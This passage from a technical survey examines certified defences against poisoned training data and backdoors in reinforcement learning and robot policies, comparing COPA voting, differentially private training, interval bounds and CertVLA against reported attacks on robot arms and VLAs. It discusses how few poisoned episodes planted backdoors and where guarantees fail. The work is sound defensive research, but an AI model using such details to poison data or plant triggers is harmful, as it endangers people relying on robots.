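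In their example, six policies choose between two actions. On the current frame the vote is 3 to 3 and ties go to the first action, so PARL tolerates no corruption. Over the last seven frames the vote is 36 to 6 for the first action. Corrupting a policy that always chose the first action shifts seven votes, making it 29 to 13. Corrupting a second makes it 22 to 20, and a third reverses the result, so TPARL tolerates two corrupted policies. DPARL tolerates only one, because an attacker who controls two policies can make it choose a one-frame window, in which the second action wins.

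Wu and colleagues tested the rules on two Atari games and a driving simulator called Highway. In Freeway, one of the games, the player crosses a busy road. These results are for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last two columns give the average number of episodes that can be changed without altering an individual action.

| Environment | Reward, one policy on all data | Reward, PARL | Reward, TPARL (four frames) | Changes tolerated, PARL | Changes tolerated, TPARL |
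| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Splitting the data reduced the reward slightly in Freeway and not measurably in Highway. The drop in Breakout is uncertain because the single policy's scores varied enormously. TPARL raised the reward slightly in Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving forward, but cut it by more than half in Highway, where a car has to react quickly. TPARL might suit a robot arm while it reaches for an object, but not when it has to close the gripper.

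Some steps are less robust than the averages suggest. An average of 2.1 in Breakout means that some steps tolerate two changes or fewer, and an attacker who controls when the trigger appears can wait for one of them. Kalra and colleagues showed how much such timing can matter in Car Racing.

### Certifying the total reward

COPA can also certify a lower limit on the reward for a whole run. For a given number of corrupted policies, it works out which actions the attacker could force at each step. In the vote of 34, 10 and 6, forcing "gas" takes 12 corrupted policies and forcing "left" takes 14, with one more needed in either case if the forced action loses ties. COPA then follows every possible action in a simulator, repeats the calculation at each new state, and takes the lowest total reward on any branch as the limit.

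This requires an environment where the same action always has the same result. The number of branches also grows very quickly, so Wu and colleagues certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. Without poisoning, the rewards over those steps were just 4 and 2. In Highway, they certified all 30 steps.

A certificate for total reward also has limited relevance to backdoors, because COPA measures reward in a clean environment, where a backdoored policy is designed to perform well. Unless the simulator includes the trigger, only the certificate for single actions limits what the trigger can do.

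### Adding noise during training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique invented to stop published statistics or models from revealing any one person's data. If one person's record barely affects the trained model, one poisoned record barely affects it either. Each training update has four steps:

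1. Draw a random batch of items.
2. Compute each item's gradient and, if it is longer than C, scale it down to length C.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise in proportion to σC, where σ is the noise level.
4. Update the policy.

To protect whole episodes, the method trains a copy of the policy on each sampled episode and clips the total change that the episode produces.

Let M(D) be the policy that this randomised training produces from dataset D. Training is differentially private if, for any D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of possible policies,

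P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means one item makes little difference, and δ allows for rare exceptions. The set S could be all policies that drop a part when a red mug is in view, so the inequality limits backdoors even if nobody has identified the trigger.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of training runs on clean data would produce a policy with that fault, ε is 0.05 and δ is negligible. One poisoned item could raise the share to at most 1.05%. If the attacker changes r items, the share can grow by a factor of up to e^(rε), so 20 items could raise it to at most 2.7%. For 100 items the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the share.

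How the privacy loss is added up over thousands of updates makes a large difference to the guarantee. Liu and colleagues get their best results from Rényi differential privacy, a variant with tighter accounting. In one Freeway test, it certified single actions against an average of 58.7 changed episodes, compared with 0.7 under the standard accounting at the same noise level.

### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

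For single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and let them vote. Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained policy picks the leading action, and p₂ the probability that it picks a given rival. If δ is negligible, r changes can't alter the winner as long as

e^(−rε) × p₁ > e^(rε) × p₂

The votes only give estimates of p₁ and p₂. Even if all 50 policies choose the same one of two actions, their votes show with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 86% and p₂ at most 14%. With ε at 0.05, these bounds certify 18 changes. More policies would narrow the estimates and raise the number of certified changes. DPA has no such uncertainty, because it certifies the vote of the particular policies the owner has trained.

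For total reward, let J be the average over both training runs and test runs, and b the highest possible reward. Then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ)

where ε and δ are now the values for all r changes together. The Rényi version is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (b^(−1/α) × J(clean))^(α/(α−1))

where α is a number above 1 that sets how the method measures privacy loss. Neither formula depends on the type of action or on whether the environment is predictable, so both work for continuous actions and for environments with an element of chance.

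Liu and colleagues estimate J(clean) from 500 test runs, ten for each of 50 policies. To reach 99.9% confidence, they subtract about 8.7% of b from the estimate. That figure assumes that all 500 runs are independent, but runs of the same policy are not. If only the 50 policies count as independent, they should subtract about 28% of b, so the published bounds may be somewhat too high.

An owner also needs clean data to measure J(clean). If the data may already be poisoned, the owner can measure only the suspect policies, so the bound is most useful for predicting what a future attack could do.

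### How the noise method compares with COPA

Liu and colleagues used two million recorded steps for each environment, which came to 976 episodes of Freeway, 3,648 of Breakout and 2,000 of Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. For comparison, they also ran COPA's PARL rule with 50 policies. These results are for DQN:

| Game | Defence | Average reward | Changed episodes tolerated, average per action |
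| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

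At about the same reward, the noise method tolerated nearly six times as many changed episodes as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. COPA did worse in Freeway in this comparison than in its own paper, where the average was 16.8, but Wu and colleagues had 121,892 episodes to divide among the policies. COPA with 50 policies also can't certify more than 25 changes, however large the dataset, whereas the noise method has no such limit.

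Liu and colleagues report that in Freeway their noise-based method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of the training data poisoned, against 0.008% for COPA. The two percentages appear to use different totals, which would greatly exaggerate the gap. If so, they come to about 70 of 976 episodes for the noise-based method and about 10 of 121,892 for COPA, a sevenfold difference instead of a 900-fold one. The same calculation for Breakout gives about 75 episodes against 16.

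Half Cheetah is the closest of these environments to a real robot, because its actions are continuous. Noise level 2 lowered the average reward from 96.5 to 87.0. The guaranteed reward was 48.8 with 200 of the 2,000 episodes changed and 23.2 with 400 changed. In tests, the stronger of two attacks lowered the reward only to 68.5 with 200 episodes changed and 61.0 with 400. Both attacks altered the recorded rewards rather than planting a backdoor, so the tests don't show how close a better attack could come to the guaranteed minimum.

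### What carries over to behaviour cloning

The certificates for votes and medians apply unchanged to behaviour cloning, since the proofs use only the policies' outputs, not how the policies learned. An owner could use COPA's certificate for single actions on the Car Racing policy, which picks from five actions. Policies that generate actions from random noise, such as SmolVLA, would need fixed noise so that the same observation always gives the same output.

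COPA's certificate for total reward doesn't carry over to a real arm, because the same command never has quite the same result twice.

The noise method should carry over well in theory. Standard tools already offer private training for supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. An owner can replace reward with task success, so that b is 1 and J is the success rate. The bound also holds with a trigger in view, as long as both sides of the inequality assume the trigger is there. Suppose the trigger is a red mug on the table, cleanly trained policies would succeed in 90% of attempts with the mug there, and the total ε is 0.5. Poisoned policies must then succeed in at least 55% on average. The owner can't measure the 90% without knowing the trigger, but could reasonably expect clean policies to cope with a mug. However, the 55% is an average over training runs, so a robot that uses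 a single trained policy could have one that succeeds less often.

Small datasets are a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues drew about 32 items per batch, so each of Freeway's 976 episodes would enter about 3% of the updates, while each of 50 demonstrations would enter 64%. Much of the protection comes from leaving most items out of each update. Training on 50 demonstrations would therefore need far more noise for the same protection, and the policy might not learn the task. The certificate for single actions also covers only a fixed list of actions. For continuous actions, an owner could apply the same inequality to the probability that an action exceeds a safe limit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

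There also seems to be no published certificate from voting or added noise for a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The nearest result comes from the interval method, which Sosnin and colleagues applied to a network that predicts steering from driving images. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) defends behaviour cloning against poisoned data by giving less weight to episodes that look unlike a small vetted set. Like the activation filters, it therefore depends on poisoned data looking different from clean data.

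*CertVLA* (2026) provides certificates for VLAs against visual attacks on a robot in use, but not against poisoned training data. These certificates cover changes confined to a limited part of the image. A trigger such as a patch or a mug is also a change of this kind, so the same approach might limit some backdoors with visible triggers.

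## How large an attack do the present guarantees rule out on a robot?

No published certificate against poisoned data yet rules out even a small backdoor in a robot policy trained from demonstrations. The closest result limits the effect of an attacker slightly changing the steering angles in a driving dataset without changing the images. Certificates for offline reinforcement learning cover larger attacks, but only in games and simulators.

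### What a certificate promises when the trigger is in view

A poisoning certificate compares the trained policy with a clean policy, the one that the same training run would have produced from untampered data. If the certificate covers the trained policy's action on an image that contains the trigger, the clean policy would take the same action on that image. Either policy may still act differently without the trigger.

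For a continuous action such as a steering angle, let π be the trained policy, π₀ its clean twin, x an ordinary image and x′ the same image with the trigger added. Then

|π(x′) − π₀(x)| ≤ |π(x′) − π₀(x′)| + |π₀(x′) − π₀(x)|

A poisoning certificate limits the first term on the right. The second term is the clean twin's reaction to the altered image, which needs a separate guarantee. If the certificate limits the effect of poisoning to 2 degrees, but a sticker makes the clean twin swerve by 15 degrees, the car could still steer 17 degrees away from its normal course.

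The experiment on the SO-101 arm shows how much the second term can matter. Bühler and Schutera found that an unpoisoned policy completed about 50% of its runs without the trigger word and 27.8% with it. A perfect poisoning certificate would therefore guarantee only this unpoisoned policy's performance, a 27.8% success rate when the trigger word is present.

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which tracks an interval for every weight, can bound both terms together if the defender specifies a set of allowed triggers, such as all those that change no pixel of an image by more than ε.

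Sosnin and colleagues say that methods based on splitting the data can't be used to reason about backdoors in this way. A vote among separately trained policies can certify the action on a triggered image once the robot has received it, but it can't show in advance that no trigger would work. That would also require guarantees against altered inputs for the individual policies.

### Retinal scans

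The only AGT experiment on backdoors uses a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The network has two convolutional layers followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without scans of drusen, small deposits under the retina, using a method meant to make it robust to altered images. They then fine-tuned the dense layer on data that included drusen scans, which they assumed an attacker might have poisoned.

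Certified backdoor accuracy is the share of test scans that the network provably classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within set limits on poisoning and on the trigger. Even with no poisoning, it fell below 50% when the trigger could change each pixel by 0.009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 256 shades in an ordinary greyscale image. A visible patch alters fewer pixels but changes them far more.

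This doesn't prove that such small changes would fool the network on half the scans, because AGT's bounds are valid but loose, and it can fail to certify a prediction that no attacker could change. Sosnin and colleagues say the network is highly susceptible to altered inputs, but that a tighter method could give stronger guarantees at test time. Either way, the backdoor guarantee was already weak before they allowed for any poisoned training data.

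The results are better when the test scans are unaltered. An owner who distrusts the new data could keep using the network from before fine-tuning, so its accuracy is the natural baseline. In batches of 6,000 scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell to this baseline when the attacker could change about 500 scans by up to 0.02 per pixel. When the attacker could change only labels, it fell to the baseline at about 600 wrong labels per batch. An attacker who could replace whole examples weakened the guarantee further.

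Sosnin and colleagues also tried an actual attack, labelling randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed above the certified minimum, as it must if the bounds are valid. Choosing scans at random is a weak attack, so the result doesn't show how close a cleverer attacker could bring accuracy to that minimum.

### Steering angles

The AGT test closest to imitation learning uses PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos from Udacity's self-driving dataset, then fine-tuned it on a sixth with difficult lighting. They updated only the dense layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons, and kept the convolutional layers fixed.

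The attacker in this test could change the recorded steering angles but not the images. In one illustrated case, the attacker could move 300 angles in each batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01, which is about 0.6 degrees if the angles are in radians, as in Udacity's recordings. Fine-tuning improved the predictions on the new video, and AGT gave a range around each predicted angle. The guaranteed bound on the error grew with the number of poisoned angles, and how fast it grew depended strongly on how far the attacker could move each one.

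This attacker could plant a backdoor only by using something already in the video, such as a particular road sign, and changing the steering angles recorded near it. The poisoned examples would still show a steering change of only 0.6 degrees. The red-patch attack on Car Racing falls outside this budget because it changes the images, not the recorded actions.

The test used recorded images with no added trigger. The network did not drive a car, so its predictions had no effect on the next frame. The experiment therefore certifies individual predictions but does not show what would happen if a car acted on them.

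### Comparison with voting

On handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with the voting method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) against an attacker who could change only labels. As is common in such tests, they treated the images as clean and first compressed each one to 32 numbers. AGT did not certify higher accuracy than DPA for any number of changed labels, but it beat randomised smoothing, another certified method, when there were only a few.

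DPA used 3,000 networks in that comparison, while AGT used one. A robot owner with little computer memory might still choose AGT, but the result is no reason to expect a stronger guarantee from it.

The result would probably be worse for a larger policy. In tests on household electricity data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted a number from 11 inputs, using about two million examples. Adding neurons or layers to this network loosened the guarantee.

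### From one action to a whole run

A small certified error in each action can become a large error by the end of a task. Let d be the distance between the robot's position and where its clean twin would have been, and let e be the most that poisoning can add to this distance in one step. The robot keeps observing and correcting, which multiplies the existing distance by a factor a at each step. Then

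d after the next step ≤ a × d + e

The bound starts at zero and after t steps is e(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), or te if a = 1. The table gives it as a multiple of e.

| Steps | Errors shrink by 5% a step (a = 0.95) | Errors persist (a = 1) | Errors grow by 5% a step (a = 1.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 50 | 18 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 2,610 |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 346,000 |

If e is a tenth of a millimetre, the arm stays within 2 millimetres of its clean path in the first case, however long the task lasts. In the last case, it could be 26 centimetres away after 100 steps. A certificate that is enough for a robot that corrects its errors could therefore be useless for one that amplifies them. Behaviour cloning does not guarantee that a policy will correct its errors, because the demonstrations may never show how to recover from one.

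Policies that output several actions at once make this worse. *SilentDrift*, an attack on VLAs, exploits the way many of these models choose a whole chunk of movements before receiving another image. If each movement is relative to the last position, small errors add up within the chunk and nothing corrects them. With a chunk of 50 actions, an error of half a millimetre per action becomes 25 millimetres by the end of the chunk. *SilentDrift* reports that the poisoned recordings look the same as successful demonstrations.

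The formula also assumes that the bound e holds in every position the robot reaches. A certificate calculated on recorded observations doesn't establish this, since tampering may take the robot to positions that weren't recorded. The robot would have to recompute the certificate as it moved and stop if the range became too wide. Even then, the formula works only for errors that build up smoothly. If the gripper opens whenever one output exceeds 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the robot drop the part.

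Certificates on total reward avoid adding up errors step by step. COPA uses a simulator to follow every action the attacker could force, and the noise method of Liu and colleagues bounds the average reward directly. The noise bound contains no term for the number of steps, so it doesn't weaken over a long task as an action certificate does when errors grow. But it doesn't constrain any particular movement, so an arm could meet its guaranteed average and still hit someone on a bad run.

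### Certified budgets beside attacks that worked

The published guarantees cover very different kinds of change, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Source and task | What the attacker may change | What the certificate guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sosnin and colleagues, retinal scans | About 500 of 6,000 scans per batch, by up to 0.02 per pixel | About the accuracy the network had before fine-tuning |
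| Sosnin and colleagues, steering | 300 of 10,000 angles per batch, by up to 0.01 | A range for each predicted angle |
| Wu and colleagues, Freeway | 16.8 of 121,892 episodes on average (0.014%) | The same action on a given frame |
| Liu and colleagues, Freeway | 102.4 of 976 episodes on average (10.5%) | The same action on a given frame, with high probability |
| Liu and colleagues, Half Cheetah | 200 of 2,000 episodes (10%) | Average reward of at least 48.8, compared with 87.0 without poisoning |

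The last two budgets can fail to cover an attack that marks only a small share of frames, because Liu and colleagues count episodes in these results, and scattered frames can fall in nearly every episode. In Car Racing, Kalra and colleagues needed to mark only 2.31% of frames. If an attacker marks that share at random across a dataset, the chance that a 1,000-frame episode contains no marked frame is less than one in a billion, so practically every such episode is changed. A budget of 10% would cover the attack only if the marked frames all came from a few contributors' episodes.

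The attacks on real arms altered or added only a few episodes, so we can work out how many shares of the data an owner would have needed to stop them. To tolerate r bad episodes, the owner needs at least 2r + 1 policies, each trained on its own share, even if every clean policy proposes a safe action. The table assumes that changing an episode can't move it to another policy's share.

| Attack | Bad episodes | Fewest policies needed | Episodes for each policy |
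| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop object, industrial arms | 5 of 50 | 11 | 4 or 5 |
| Trigger word, SO-101 arm | 3 of 323 | 7 | About 46 |
| Trigger word, SO-101 arm | 1 of 321 | 3 | 107 |

On the industrial arms, where Zhang and colleagues altered five episodes, each policy would have to learn the task from four or five demonstrations and never propose an unsafe action when it mattered. Current methods are unlikely to achieve this. The SO-101 arm looks more promising because 46 demonstrations might teach a policy something useful. But even the policy trained on all 320 clean episodes completed only about half its runs, and one trained on 46 would probably do worse.

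An attack with a single poisoned episode would be the easiest to rule out, but there is limited evidence that one episode is enough for an attack to work. Poisoning one episode lowered the success rate with the trigger word from 27.8% to 6.7%, a drop too large to be explained by chance in the 90 trials alone. However, Bühler and Schutera trained only one policy on each dataset, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the drop.

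That policy also hadn't learned the attacker's chosen action, which was to hold a fixed pose. On held-out recordings, it predicted movements about as accurately with the trigger word as without it. The robot still reached towards the brick but usually failed to finish the task. With three poisoned episodes, the robot locked into the attacker's pose regardless of where the trigger word appeared in the instruction. So three is the smallest number of poisoned episodes shown to plant the intended backdoor on this arm.

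These guarantees depend heavily on how the number of poisoned episodes needed for an attack grows with the dataset. Bühler and Schutera consider a community collection of 22,900 episodes. If an attacker would need to poison 1% of it, or about 230 episodes, the owner would need at least 461 voting policies, each trained on about 50 episodes. If three poisoned episodes were still enough, seven policies would do, each trained on about 3,270 episodes. In a larger dataset, a fixed number of poisoned episodes is harder to find with spectral signatures but easier to tolerate with a vote.

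No certificate's budget covers the 1% attack by Huang and colleagues, because their attacker also controls the training. They also tested two earlier attacks in which 1% of the demonstrations are poisoned and training is ordinary. These attacks redirected 2.6% to 35.6% of triggered runs to the attacker's task, depending on the model and task set. A certificate covering 1% of the data would still be useful against a contributor who could poison that much of it.

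### The gap to a 7-billion-parameter model

The original PilotNet has about 250,000 weights, roughly half of them in the dense layers. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., 2025) introduced a VLA for cheap hardware that has about 450 million weights, 1,800 times as many as PilotNet. OpenVLA has 7 billion, about 28,000 times as many as PilotNet.

Training length may be an even bigger obstacle for AGT, because its intervals widen with every update. The settings that Sosnin and colleagues list for PilotNet imply at most eight updates, while the last stage of training on the SO-101 arm, which included the poisoned episodes, took 40,000.

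Exact methods don't close the gap either. Analysing a whole training run as one problem requires a separate copy of the weights for every update, as Sosnin and colleagues explain in their later work on AGT. If all of SmolVLA's weights changed during those 40,000 updates, the copies would contain 18 trillion variables, not counting any for the training data.

Voting doesn't have this problem, because its proof doesn't depend on the size of the networks. Seven copies of OpenVLA would take about 98 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is a lot of memory but feasible. They would take much less if they shared a trusted base model and stored only their differences from it. But there seems to be no published certificate against poisoned data for a VLA of this size, from voting or any other method.

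*CertVLA* does provide certificates at this scale, but against changes to the camera image while the robot works. It covers parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that any patch up to a given size is completely hidden by at least one of them. For each action, the method works as follows:

1. Hide one part of the image with a mask and compute the policy's action.
2. Add each possible second mask in turn and recompute the action.
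3. If all the results agree closely enough with the first, carry out the first action and certify it.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, carry out the best candidate without a certificate.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so a certified action is close to one the policy would choose without seeing the patch. The whole run is certified only if every action is. With an 8-by-8 set of masks, certifying one action takes about 65 evaluations of the policy, or more than six seconds at OpenVLA's speed if they are done one after another.

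These are the average results on LIBERO under patch attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed with the defence | Completed with every action certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

The last column comes from runs under particular attacks, so it isn't a guaranteed success rate against every patch. A different patch could make more actions fail the check. A certified run is also guaranteed to succeed only if every sequence of actions within the tolerance completes the task, which *CertVLA* states as a separate assumption. The tolerance comes from clean runs, and the main tests set it so that up to half of new clean runs could fail to be certified.

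On a real arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten runs without a patch and four of ten with one. With the defence, it completed six of ten patched runs, and three of those six had a certificate for every action.

The proof in *CertVLA* doesn't require the policy's weights to be clean, so it should also apply to a backdoored policy if the trigger is small enough to fit under a mask in every camera view. The certified action would then be close to one that the policy would choose with the trigger hidden. The paper doesn't test any backdoors, and its masks can't hide a trigger word or an unusual arm posture.
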